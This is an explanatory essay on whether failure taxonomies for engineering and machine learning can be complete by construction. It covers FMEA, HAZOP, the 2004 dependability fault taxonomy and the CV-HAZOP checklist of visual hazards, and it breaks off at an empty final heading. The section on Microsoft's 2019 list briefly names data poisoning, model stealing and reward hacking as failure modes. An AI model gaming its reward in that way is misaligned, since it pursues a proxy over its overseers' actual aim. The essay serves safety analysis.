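# Completeness by construction in machine-learning failure taxonomies

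## What it means to derive a failure list instead of collecting one

A failure taxonomy is a classified list of failure modes, the ways in which a component, a process or a whole system can fail to do what its designers intended. Engineers have long kept such lists for weapons and chemical plants, and researchers now write them for machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Letting spam through is one failure mode of a spam filter, and discarding a message from the user's bank is another.

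An author can collect a list of failures by reading papers and accident reports and asking experts what they remember. The author can also derive the list by writing down a model of the system (its parts, the stages it passes through, the properties it should keep, and its boundaries) and applying a rule that turns the model into categories. The quality of a collected list depends on its sources. A derived taxonomy often comes with a bolder claim, called completeness by construction, that every possible failure has a place in it because the rule leaves no gaps. This claim rests partly on elementary mathematics and partly on engineering judgement, and the two are easy to confuse. The desire for this kind of completeness predates machine learning and comes from the worksheets of safety engineers.

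### Two worksheets

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part and records how each part could fail, what would follow, and what could catch or prevent the failure. Under the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the analyst defines the system and its functions, draws block diagrams, and identifies the failure modes of every item and interface. The analyst rates the worst potential consequence of each failure mode on a four-step scale from minor to catastrophic, then records how an operator would detect the failure and what design change would remove it. That standard excluded software. The current international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software and human action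 in any combination. Its scope does not exclude learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data.

If an analyst underrates a failure, a reviewer can see its row in the worksheet and object. But if the analyst never thought of the failure, it has no row, so there is no rating to dispute and nobody is responsible for a fix. On paper, this gap looks the same as a safe system. The US Department of Defense addressed the problem partly by requiring analysts to check every output against seven typical conditions. For a cooling pump, these would be starting too early, failing to start on time, running intermittently, failing to stop, failing mid-run, pumping weakly, and any other condition specific to the system. The final report must also list every item the analysts left out, with a reason for each, so that somebody can at least question those decisions.

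A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from the operation of a plant, not from its hardware. A team of about five to eight people goes through a drawing of the plant one pipe or vessel at a time. The designer explains what that section should do, and the team then works through a set of guide words, short prompts such as "no", "more" or "reverse". A guide word combined with a parameter such as flow or temperature names a deviation from the intended state. The team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough.

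The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) uses the example of a fictional refinery that recovers kerosene from waste solvent. When the team considers "high flow" on the feed line, it identifies a faulty flow controller and a flooded column, and recommends a separate alarm. When it considers "reverse flow" at the condenser, it finds a less obvious hazard, which is that the column can suck in air as it cools after shutdown. That air might form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start.

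The two methods have different weaknesses. An FMEA begins by treating each failure as the only one in the system, and the New South Wales Department of Planning considers it ineffective at finding accidents that happen only when several parts fail together. A HAZOP begins from the deviation, so the team has to rely on judgement and experience to identify the causes.

*HAZOP* (Borrelli, 2015), a University of Idaho textbook chapter, presents the second method as a grid of thirteen parameters by seven guide words. About fifty of the 91 squares have an entry. The others are blank, presumably because a phrase like "reverse temperature" means nothing. Leaving these squares blank is an example of pruning, the removal of combinations that an analyst judges impossible, meaningless or unlikely.

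In its guidelines, the New South Wales Department of Planning says that guide words ensure that the team's questions explore "every conceivable way in which operation could deviate from the design intention". It also offers its guide words only as examples and advises teams to add others where a facility needs them. These statements are consistent only if "every conceivable way" means every way that the parameters and guide words chosen for the grid can express. People make that choice, and the international HAZOP standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), treats the selection of properties to examine as partly subjective, since more than one selection may serve the purpose.

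### A collected list: Microsoft in 2019

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), from Microsoft and Harvard, made one of the first industrial failure lists for machine learning by collecting known failures. More than 200 papers on adversarial attacks had appeared in two years, and they wanted to put attacks and accidents in one document. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary subverts the system. For example, poisoning contaminates the training data, and model stealing rebuilds a model from its answers to queries. The paper also lists six unintentional failures, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". These include reward hacking, where a system that learns from rewards exploits a mismatch between the stated reward and the true aim, and distributional shift, where a system cannot adapt to an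 environment unlike the one in which its developers tested it. The researchers revised an early version after feedback from teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. They call the result a "living document", warn that it may be incomplete, and undertake to update it as more failures are discovered.

Microsoft followed the list with a matrix of attacks, developed with partners in 2020, and a separate taxonomy for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, published in April 2025, according to its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The agent taxonomy was not purely collected, since the company's testers ran an FMEA on models of current and expected agent systems, according to the abstract of Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI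 systems* (2026) still added seven failure modes after a year of red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

The 2019 list is still worth studying because its faults are ones that collecting failures tends to produce. On 15 December 2019, the safety engineer Ganesh Pai commented on it on a mailing list for system safety specialists. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Pai (2019) observed that many of the entries look like failures of software components built with machine learning, while others are failures of the steps in developing those components, and so potential causes of the component failures. Pai asked whether it was common to combine the two, but did not identify specific entries.

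"Incomplete testing" describes a lapse by developers, whereas distributional shift, on the same list, describes something the finished system does. One accident can easily belong to both categories. Suppose the wind knocks down a stop sign and a self-driving car drives on without stopping. The environment has changed, and the developers never tested the car with missing signs. Someone counting accidents by category would have to count this one twice or choose a category arbitrarily.

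The list has a gap as well as an overlap. A programming slip that crashes the system fits neither half. It is not an intentional failure, because no adversary is involved, and it is not an unintentional one as the list defines it, because a crash is not a formally correct outcome. Siva Kumar and colleagues never claimed to cover everything, but no rule generated the rows, so a reader has nothing to check them against and cannot tell whether such gaps are few or many.

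### Generating the categories by rule

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, make much the same distinction for classifications of any kind. They call a taxonomy inductive if it is built from observed cases and deductive if it is derived from a theory or a conceptual scheme. Of the 73 papers they surveyed from information systems, computer science and business, 27 took an inductive approach, 19 a deductive one, 24 an intuitive one, and three some other approach.

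Most derived failure taxonomies use one of two rules. Crossing takes two or more dimensions, each with a list of values, and forms one category, or cell, for every combination of values. Borrelli's grid, for example, crosses parameters with guide words. Exhaustive division splits the whole class of failures by a question whose answers cover every case, then splits the parts again, as a decision tree does. The first question might be whether the failure began before release, and the next, for failures that did, whether a person's action started it.

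A small crossing shows the mechanics. Let a machine-learning system pass through three stages: data preparation, training and use. Give it three components, namely the dataset, the model and the surrounding software. For the properties, borrow the triad from computer security that Siva Kumar and colleagues apply to attacks. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can get at a component, integrity that only they can modify it, and availability that they can in fact reach it. Three times three times three makes 27 cells. Nine of them belong to the training stage, and each has room for failures such as these:

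| Training stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | An outsider reads the training records | An attacker slips false records in | The storage server goes down |
| Model | Someone copies the half-trained model | An intruder alters the saved model | A disk fault destroys the only saved copy |
| Software | A log file exposes the training code | An intruder edits the training code | The program that schedules training jobs hangs |

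Filling the table took no incident reports, only the grid and a little thought. The guarantee behind it fits into a short theorem.

Theorem. If each dimension in a set assigns exactly one value to every item in a domain, then every item falls in exactly one cell.

Every item belongs to exactly one cell because it has exactly one value on each dimension. Together, those values define its cell, and any other cell would require a different value on at least one dimension.

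Some cells may be empty, which does not harm the result. The same argument applies to decision trees. If every question has exactly one answer for each failure that reaches it, each failure follows a single path to a single end point. Nickerson and colleagues include this premise in their definition of a taxonomy, which requires the values on each dimension to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. They report that some published taxonomies in their survey do not meet this requirement.

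The proof is trivial, but its premise is hard to satisfy. It requires a fixed domain, a value for every item on every dimension, and values that do not overlap. The 27-cell grid currently meets none of these conditions.

Nobody has yet defined the domain, meaning what counts as a failure of this system and where the system ends. It is unclear, for example, whether a doctor misreading a correct output counts. The US Department of Defense requires contractors to write down such ground rules, including what constitutes a failure of each item, and to make every effort to do so before the analysis begins. The New South Wales Department of Planning's refinery study covers only normal operation, and according to the guidelines, a full study that included start-up and shutdown might recommend more changes.

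An annotator who is authorised to edit the dataset might mislabel a thousand photographs by mistake. No unauthorised party has read or modified the data, and the data remain available. This is a real failure, but it has no value on the third dimension and therefore no cell in the taxonomy. Adding a value called "other" would make the completeness theorem hold, but an exhaustive taxonomy can still be useless.

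Overlap is just as easy to find. Siva Kumar and colleagues record an attack through flaws in a system's software dependencies as compromising confidentiality, integrity and availability, which would put one failure in three cells. One fix is to replace the three properties with the seven possible sets of one or more of them. Every breach then has exactly one value, but the grid grows from 27 cells to 63.

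Even with these repairs, the analyst gets only relative completeness, meaning that every failure the system model can express has a cell. A failure the model cannot express lies outside the domain, so it doesn't count as a counterexample, however much damage it does.

### Three things that "complete" can mean

An author who calls a failure list complete may mean that every failure has a category, but a reader may think that analysts have examined every category, or even found every concrete failure in each one. The theorem establishes only which category a failure belongs to once somebody has named it. It doesn't show that anybody has looked for failures in that category. Nickerson and colleagues had already found that the related word "comprehensive" can mean either that a taxonomy can classify all known objects in its domain or that it includes all the dimensions of interest. Neither meaning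 involves searching within the categories.

Practice in the process industries shows how the three meanings differ. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies that operated offshore installations, as part of a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. They judged that HAZOP achieves a high level of completeness in the deviations a team considers, but that achieving the same for hazards depends on how skilfully the leader and members interpret the guide words. A team can consider the right deviation and still miss one of its causes or consequences.

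In the same survey, Rushton and colleagues asked how the companies kept their minutes, which affects whether anyone can tell that a team examined every category. Only a minority made an entry for every guide word, whether or not they found a hazard. Others recorded all the hazards they found, or only the points that needed action. In those minutes, a missing entry might mean that the team considered a deviation and dismissed it, or that nobody raised it. The New South Wales Department of Planning still accepts recording by exception in most cases, because it reduces the secretary's work and keeps attention on the actions needed.

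The refinery example shows, probably by accident, that a study can include a deviation and still miss one of its causes. The fictional team examined "high temperature" in the furnace, and the minutes list three groups of causes: a high product load, a failed temperature controller or gas valve, and a partly blocked or poorly performing heat exchanger. They omit a leaking pipe that drains away the hot oil, a cause given in the recommendations earlier in the same document.

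## Eight two-way distinctions: the 2004 taxonomy of computer faults

Dependability is the study of when users can justifiably trust a computer system's service. Specialists in the field classify causes directly instead of working back to them from deviations. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sorts all the faults that may affect a system during its life by eight two-way distinctions, called viewpoints.

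### From fault to failure

In this scheme a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is an event in which the system stops delivering correct service. Suppose a programmer writing a hospital's dosing software forgets to check for division by zero. The missing check is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When somebody enters a zero, the fault becomes active and puts a wrong number in memory, which is an error. The software fails if that number reaches the nurse's screen, but not if a later step overwrites it first.

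One system's failure is a fault for the next. When the dosing software fails, a pump that takes its rate from it has an external fault. Causes can also be traced backwards with no obvious end, since one can always ask why the programmer forgot. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell addressed this in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a 2001 report that preceded the taxonomy, where they wrote that "fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion". A maintenance engineer will stop tracing causes at a different point from a semiconductor physicist.

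*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses these words in a different order. It follows an international vocabulary in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so the error comes first. Anyone comparing two fault lists has to check which convention each one follows.

The eight viewpoints apply to faults. Avižienis and colleagues classify failures separately, from four viewpoints: whether the content or the timing of the service is wrong, whether the system signals the failure, whether all users see the same thing, and how bad the consequences are. The first viewpoint may distinguish very little among failures of learned components. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the safety standard for road vehicles, argues that faults peculiar to machine learning can only raise a component's error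 rate, and so produce one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. If so, nearly all of these faults lead to content failures, and most of the interesting variety is in the causes of those failures.

### From 256 combinations to 31

These are the viewpoints, with definitions adapted from *Threats to dependability*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Pisa:

| Viewpoint | One value | The other value |
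|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | Development: arises while people build or maintain the system | Operational: arises during use |
| System boundaries | Internal: originates inside the system | External: originates outside and gets in |
| Phenomenological cause | Natural: no human takes part | Human-made: results from human action |
| Dimension | Hardware | Software, meaning programs or data |
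| Objective | Malicious | Non-malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate: follows from a harmful decision | Non-deliberate: introduced without awareness |
| Capability | Accidental | Incompetence: people or organisations lack the skill |
| Persistence | Permanent: stays until someone corrects it | Transient: disappears by itself |

Eight viewpoints with two values each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The crossing theorem would give each fault one cell if every fault had exactly one value on every viewpoint, but some viewpoints don't apply to some faults. A lightning strike has no objective, intent or capability, so three of the eight don't apply to it. Avižienis and colleagues also regard intent and capability as inapplicable to malicious faults. They identify 31 combinations as "likely".

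They state only the first and last totals. The steps between them can be worked out from the tree of fault classes, which Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, reproduced in their slides for a 2004 congress:

| Step | Reduction | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Cross all eight viewpoints | | 256 |
| Merge combinations that differ only on an inapplicable viewpoint | 160 | 96 |
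| Remove natural software faults | 8 | 88 |
| Remove external development faults | 22 | 66 |
| Remove transient development faults | 11 | 55 |
| Remove human-made faults that arise inside the system during use | 20 | 35 |
| Remove four kinds of non-malicious external fault | 4 | 31 |

The merging step is close to pure deduction if one accepts that nature has no motives. The next two steps follow from definitions. Avižienis and colleagues define natural faults as hardware faults, and they group all external faults as interaction faults, which by their account occur only during use. The last three steps remove 35 combinations, more than are left at the end, and depend on judgement rather than deduction. Calling a combination unlikely makes a claim about how computers go wrong, which experience can overturn. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this when they write that "more combinations may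 be identified in the future".

A taxonomy's designers can choose whether to count any development faults as transient. According to De Florio's dissertation, *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016), Laprie's scheme in the 1990s had a class for temporary design faults. It held the bugs that programmers call Heisenbugs, which depend on subtle combinations of the program's state and its environment and tend to vanish when someone looks for them. In the 2004 tree, every development fault is permanent. Avižienis and colleagues treat such a bug as "elusive", a lasting flaw that is hard to activate on purpose. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the second leaves the class of transient development faults empty.

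Excluding the 20 human-made faults that arise inside the system during use is more awkward for machine learning. Imagine a recommendation system that retrains every night on the day's clicks and slowly gets worse. The flaw appears during use, in the system's own software, and no natural process causes it. An analyst can still fit it in by recording two faults, a careless design decision during development and misleading clicks from outside. Avižienis and colleagues give this approach some support by noting that an external fault usually needs an existing internal weakness to do damage. Alternatively, the analyst can call the nightly retraining maintenance, which they count as development. Either way, the analyst has to decide how to describe the fault before placing it in the tree.

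Avižienis and colleagues group the 31 mutually exclusive classes under three overlapping headings. By their numbering, 11 classes are development faults, 18 are physical faults and 18 are interaction faults. These add up to 47 because 16 classes come under two headings. For instance, a flaw in a chip's design is both a development fault and a physical one.

### How the scheme grew

The viewpoints developed over two decades of revision. A joint committee on terminology began work in 1980, and Laprie published a first synthesis in 1985. A 1992 book added malicious faults. The next major revision added faults that people introduce deliberately but without malice, such as a shortcut to save money. The 2004 taxonomy added the capability viewpoint.

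Each addition filled a gap in the previous version. Before 1992, the scheme covered only non-malicious faults, so it excluded logic bombs, which are code planted to do damage later. In the 2001 report, Avižienis and colleagues gave accidental faults and deliberate non-malicious ones the same value, so a typing slip and a knowing shortcut could fall into the same class. Until 2004, the taxonomy did not distinguish an engineer's unlucky mistake from the work of someone unfit for the job. Avižienis and colleagues added the capability viewpoint because, they wrote, a complete taxonomy "should not conceal this cause of faults". They blame organisational incompetence, for example, for the failure of a replacement US air traffic control system, which wasted $1.5 billion.

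Adding malicious faults widened the taxonomy's domain, whereas adding the capability viewpoint mostly split existing classes. For example, the 2001 tree had a place for an incompetent designer's bug but did not distinguish it from other designers' bugs.

The class counts also show that people chose and merged classes as they developed the taxonomy. De Florio reports five viewpoints and 17 classes for the 1990s scheme. The 2001 report has six criteria but a tree with only 15 classes. Crossing the criteria can't by itself explain that drop, because an extra dimension never reduces the number of cells. The 2004 version has eight viewpoints and 31 classes.

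Laprie's slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, from 2008 or later, expanded the set to thirteen viewpoints, split into those about how a fault originates and those about how it manifests itself. Two of the thirteen have three values instead of two; for example, "system faults" combines hardware and software. Crossing all thirteen would give 18,432 combinations. Laprie marked which manifestations can occur with development, physical and interaction faults, but did not enumerate the combinations.

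The 2004 paper's stated goal is to keep the taxonomy complete "to the extent that this is possible" while also keeping it simple. Avižienis and colleagues expected some challenges to come as surprises, and gave as an example the emergent properties of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Placing an unrepresentative training set

Suppose a team trains a pedestrian detector on photographs taken almost entirely by day, for cars that will also drive at night. The resulting fault seems easy to classify from four of the taxonomy's viewpoints. It arises in development. It is human-made, since people chose the photographs or neglected to take others, and Avižienis and colleagues count omissions as human actions. It is a software fault if software includes data, and it is permanent because it lasts until somebody retrains the detector. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine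 Learning for Medicine* (2021) describes biased datasets similarly, as systematic errors that result from an imperfect design process and resemble ordinary software bugs.

Even the phase is less certain than it seems. If the photographs had matched the streets at release, and electric scooters had filled those streets a year later, the mismatch would have arisen during use, even though nothing inside the detector had changed.

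The system boundary is harder still. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) includes the training data in the machine-learning system, which makes the fault internal. In *Miscomputation in software* (2017), a speaker in a dialogue considers treating training data as just one of the program's inputs. On that view, the bad photographs come from outside the system, and the fault is an external development fault, a combination that the 2004 definitions rule out.

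The other three viewpoints concern the people involved. If nobody noticed the missing night scenes, the fault is non-deliberate. If a manager knew and released the detector anyway because night photography was expensive, it is deliberate but non-malicious. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that deciding between accident and incompetence may need a board of inquiry or a court. The fault would be malicious if an attacker had removed the night photographs, but the dataset would be the same. So even with the first four viewpoints and the boundary settled, this training set could belong to any of five classes, and the detector would miss the same pedestrians in every case. Evidence of the right class would have to come from outside the dataset, perhaps from emails and personnel files.

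It is also debatable whether the dataset is the fault at all. In Burton's version of the chain, limitations in the training data cause insufficiencies in the trained model. Certain inputs, such as a dark street, trigger these insufficiencies and produce erroneous outputs, which lead to a safety failure if later processing does not catch them. This places the fault in the model and makes the data a cause of it. *Arachne* (2019), which presents a technique for repairing neural networks, raises the more basic question of whether a network that misbehaves can be said to contain a fault, but does not answer it.

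All of this assumes that missing a pedestrian at night counts as a failure. A detector might still meet its contract if the contract requires only that it find 99% of pedestrians in a daytime test. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than by the written description of that function. By this definition the detector has still failed, and the failure has uncovered a fault in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures "can be subjective and disputable" as a result, and that people may recognise one only after it has happened.

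Tying the taxonomy to a system's function suits learned components because it includes many failures that users care about but a written specification would miss. Burton considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every input except in the most trivial applications. But people who disagree about what the detector is for will also disagree about which faults need a cell in the taxonomy.

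### What machine-learning researchers have borrowed

Researchers working on learned components have borrowed the chain from fault to failure more readily than the eight viewpoints. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) adopts the 2004 taxonomy's definition of failure and adds poor training data to the sources of faults. But it organises the literature by six layers of an AI system, from the service that users see down to the infrastructure.

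*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the terms to AI agents that call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. If a bug makes a tool server return a malformed result, the server has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the agent. Because the problem is internal to the server but external to the agent, an analyst must name the system before applying the boundary viewpoint.

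*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead judges an agent against a task specification with four parts: the required outcome, conditions that must hold, authorised actions and a resource budget. An agent completes the task if the outcome condition holds at the end. This makes completion easier to check than fidelity to a system's function, but an agent could satisfy a badly written condition without giving its user what they wanted.

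Other researchers have extended related schemes. Alannsary (2026), in *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)*, added three attributes, Data, Learning and Thinking, to Orthogonal Defect Classification, a framework for software defects. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (2024) describes the 2004 taxonomy as one for computing systems and extends an automotive classification instead.

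*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) returned to collecting faults. It describes the notion of a fault as more complex in deep learning than in traditional software, and an existing, vetted taxonomy as unsuitable for its purpose. Without interviews with practitioners, the taxonomy would have completely missed 27 of its most specific categories.

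## CV-HAZOP: guide words applied to a model of computer vision

Experts can also contribute to a failure list by answering questions derived from a model. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology applied the HAZOP method to computer vision, the use of software to extract information from images. They wanted to know whether a given set of test images covers enough difficult situations.

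Nobody can test a vision system on every possible image. Even at 640 by 480 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are 256^(640 × 480) possible images, a number with about 740,000 digits. Testers therefore have to sort difficult images into classes and try at least one from each. Zendel and colleagues call the things that make an image difficult "visual hazards", and set out to write an "exhaustive checklist" of them. They preferred HAZOP to FMEA because it suits systems that analysts know little about at the start, and because its guide words help analysts come up with ideas.

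### Following the light

The AIT team's model follows information the way a refinery HAZOP follows fluids through pipes. The team define information as data to which someone has assigned a meaning. In the model, light leaves a source, travels through a medium such as air, and reaches the camera either directly or after bouncing off one or more objects. The camera, which the team call the observer, turns the light into digital data, and an algorithm extracts information from the data. Each step can reduce or distort what the next one receives. A hazard is any circumstance or relation that causes a loss of information.

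The team split this path into seven locations. The examples below come from the 2015 paper and a longer 2017 version, which Zendel reprinted in the dissertation *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023).

| Location | Example of a hazard |
|---|---|
| Light sources | A lamp shines more strongly than expected and overexposes objects |
| Medium | Fast-moving particles blur and obscure the scene |
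| Object | A surface without texture offers nothing to match between two pictures |
| Objects (several together) | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern, and the algorithm confuses them |
| Observer: optics and mechanics | Reflections between lenses leave a ghost image that looks like an object |
| Observer: electronics | A short exposure hides details in darkness |
| Algorithm | Incomplete models lead to wrong detections |

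A problem early in the path can affect everything after it, so analysts file each hazard under the location where it first occurs. The choice of seven locations is partly a matter of convenience. In a short account for a general computing audience, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger count five, because they treat all objects as one location and the whole camera as another.

### 884 prompts and 947 answers

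Each of the seven locations has parameters that describe its configuration, 52 in total. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

The team combined each of these with 17 guide words. Seven are the standard ones, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Five concern space and five concern time, including pairs such as "close/remote" and "early/late", which each count as one guide word. Multiplying 52 by 17 gives 884 combinations.

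In one cell, the location is "object", the parameter is "texture" and the guide word is "no". The experts took this to mean that an object has no texture and so appears uniform. They then considered the hazard this creates for stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. The algorithm has to find the same point in both pictures, because it calculates the point's distance from the shift between its two positions, called the disparity. On a blank white wall every point looks like its neighbours, so the algorithm cannot find reliable matches.

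People added the meaning, the consequence and the hazard to the grid's three words, "object", "texture" and "no". Another expert might read the same words as a texture that exists but is too fine for the camera to resolve, which would be a second entry from the same cell.

The 884 combinations produced 947 entries, even though some produced none, because a combination can have several meanings and a meaning can have several consequences. If, hypothetically, 184 combinations had no meaning, the other 700 would average about 1.35 entries each.

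The work took nine experts a year. At least three contributors covered each location, and they then compared and discussed their results. Zendel and colleagues counted a combination as meaningful if any contributor could interpret it, and meaningless otherwise. Some of the "meaningless" judgments are easy to accept, since "close" and "remote" have no obvious application to a camera's electronics. But the rule can't distinguish a combination that has no meaning from one whose meaning nobody thought of.

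### Trying the list on stereo images

To test the list, six experts checked whether each of the 947 entries applied to stereo vision. They judged 552 inapplicable and could not decide on 106 from the images alone, which left 289 relevant hazards. They then looked for at least one example of each in three public datasets. The two Middlebury sets show indoor still lifes, and KITTI shows road scenes filmed from a car.

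The experts outlined the affected areas, and the team ran six stereo algorithms on the images, counting a pixel as wrong if the algorithm gave no disparity or missed the reference value by two pixels or more. The last column below gives the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate over whole images, using the revised figures from 2017.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Distinct hazards found | Error ratio, lowest to highest of six algorithms |
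|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 1.15 to 1.95 |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 1.47 to 1.97 |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 1.07 to 2.31 |

Zendel and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's completeness by the share of relevant hazards found in it. KITTI scores about 26%, and the two Middlebury sets score 12% and 20%. All three lack many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor. Most of the hazards the experts found involve overexposure, underexposure, occlusion or a lack of texture.

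These percentages are less reliable than they look because the entries overlap. In the 2017 version, eight of the numbered entries that the experts found concern overexposure, and six concern underexposure. A dataset with plenty of glare could therefore score well without containing many different kinds of difficulty.

The error ratios are more convincing. All 18 are above 1, so every algorithm did worse inside the outlines on every dataset. The team also placed boxes of the same size at random in the same images. Error rates in these boxes did not differ significantly from those for whole images, but the outlined areas were significantly harder for five of the six algorithms.

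KITTI's figures deserve the least weight because its reference distances come from a laser scanner, which also performs poorly on reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials. Only 46% of KITTI's pixels have a valid reference value, and only 37% of those inside the outlines do. The hazards therefore degraded some of the data needed to measure their effects.

This experiment shows that experts who use the list can point to areas where algorithms do badly. It doesn't show that the list helped them do so, because no second group of experts marked the images without it. It also doesn't test whether the list is exhaustive, which would require checking whether any entry describes the errors outside the outlines.

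### From generic entries to new test data

The list's entries were so general that two analysts could read the same one in considerably different ways. A second 2017 paper in Zendel's dissertation addressed this practical problem. The researchers began with about 750 entries, discarded those that did not apply to stereo vision, and rewrote the remaining 350 or so as precise descriptions of what an image must contain. Many of these turned out to be duplicates or too extreme for the task, and the final checklist had 117 entries.

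Analysts applied the list of 117 hazards to five families of stereo datasets and found 48 of the hazards. KITTI had 14, down from 76 in the first study, even though the analysts included a second KITTI dataset. The new rules were stricter, requiring the affected area to be large enough to matter and to have valid reference values, but the drop also shows how much a coverage count depends on the wording of the list.

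The most useful result was probably a list of fifty hazards that appeared in none of the datasets. They included a lens with a clean crack across the centre of the image, a large concave mirror that shows part of the scene upside down, and a lamp whose reflection falls on the line along which a stereo algorithm searches for matches. Someone who collects failures from existing datasets would be unlikely to find these.

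In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues used the list to design a dataset for software that labels each part of a road scene as car, pavement, person and so on. They merged the relevant hazards into ten groups, giving up most of the list's detail, because real footage does not supply enough examples of every hazard and a blurred picture rarely shows whether the camera moved or was out of focus. In the slides for *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* (2018), Murschitz describes the groups as based on a hazard's influence on the image, such as blur, distortion and overexposure. The original grid classifies causes, but testers who have only the picture can often identify just the effect.

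For each image, the researchers recorded whether each group of hazards was absent, mild or severe, so that they could estimate how much a hazard reduced an algorithm's score. The benchmark has 141 ordinary test images and 15 negative ones, including an aquarium and a close-up of an anthill. On the negative images, a good system should recognise that it cannot do its job. A successor dataset has more than 5,000 driving scenes. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) describes experimental classifiers that help find images with visual hazards automatically.

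### How exhaustive the checklist is

The word "exhaustive" fits the prompts because the experts considered all 884 combinations of the 52 parameters and 17 guide words the team had fixed. Anyone can check this by going through the grid.

The 947 entries are not guaranteed to be complete, because no rule derives the meanings of a prompt. Under the procedure, a cell is complete once an expert thinks of one reading of, for example, "object, texture, no", even if a more dangerous reading exists. Rushton and colleagues reached a similar judgement about offshore HAZOPs, where teams covered the deviations well but needed skill to find the hazards.

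Completeness also depends on the choice of parameters. According to the 2017 version of the paper, too few parameters for a location will probably leave gaps in the analysis, and too many create redundant work. That version gives no test for whether the number is right.

Zendel and colleagues ended their paper more modestly than they began it, writing that the checklist "is not considered final" and that they planned to add lessons from testing and from systems in use. By 2023 the published list had grown by 523 entries to 1,470. Some of the new entries may be specialised versions of old ones, which users can add, so the growth doesn't prove that the original experts missed 523 hazards. It does show that people could still find new answers to put in a complete grid.

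The team could have estimated how many hazards they had missed. Suppose two analysts work independently on one location. The first finds 60 hazards, the second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second analyst has then found half of the first one's hazards. If the second analyst also found about half of all the hazards, the total is about 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 are missing. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of animal populations.

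The estimate would probably be too low for a HAZOP, since experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things. It would still be a better guide to completeness than the size of the merged list. Zendel and colleagues assigned several people to every location, but they report the merged total and not how much the individual lists overlapped.

### Where learning fits in

The model covers a picture's path from the light source to the output, but it has no step in which people collect training images, label them or train a network on them. Learned behaviour still has a place in the model, because the algorithm is one of the seven locations. However, Zendel and colleagues describe the algorithm's own losses in terms of rounding errors and similar processing effects, which suits hand-written programs. The six stereo algorithms in their test were all hand-written, although the second 2017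 study added one that used a trained neural network.

The algorithm entry in the table of locations illustrates the difficulty. It comes from applying "part of" to the parameter "models". The experts took this to mean that the models are incomplete, so the system makes wrong detections when it relies on them.

The pedestrian detector trained on daytime photographs fails on a dark street where a better-trained one succeeds. The checklist has many entries about darkness, from weak lamps to short exposures, but an analyst could only file the reason for this difference under something like "models are incomplete". The same entry would have to cover the effects of wrong labels, of photographs from a single country, and of false records planted by an attacker. These problems need different remedies, but following the path of the light gives an analyst no reason to separate them. The filing rule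 makes them even easier to overlook, because a dark street first loses information at the light source, well before the algorithm is involved.

The 2015 model also assumes that every interpretation needed for the task is available at the start. In a learned component, much of that interpretation comes from labels that people attached to the training images, sometimes wrongly. A wrong label causes no loss of information between the light source and the camera.

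The researchers suggest using their method to choose training data as well as test data. A developer who went through the list of hazards would notice if the training set had no night scenes, but not if a tenth of the pedestrians were mislabeled, because the hazards describe scenes and cameras, not labels.

The WildDash paper acknowledges that the origin of a learned system's errors is often hard to trace, and it proposes a statistical remedy. If a system fails on a significant number of test images with a certain hazard, testers can conclude that it is not robust against that hazard. This identifies the conditions in which the system fails but not the flaw in its training. The paper also raises the concern that existing driving datasets contain too many scenes from Western countries, but it treats this bias separately from the visual hazards. Later methods such as HILLS, a HAZOP-like analysis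 for systems with learned components, include the development process in their model of the system.

### The York alternative

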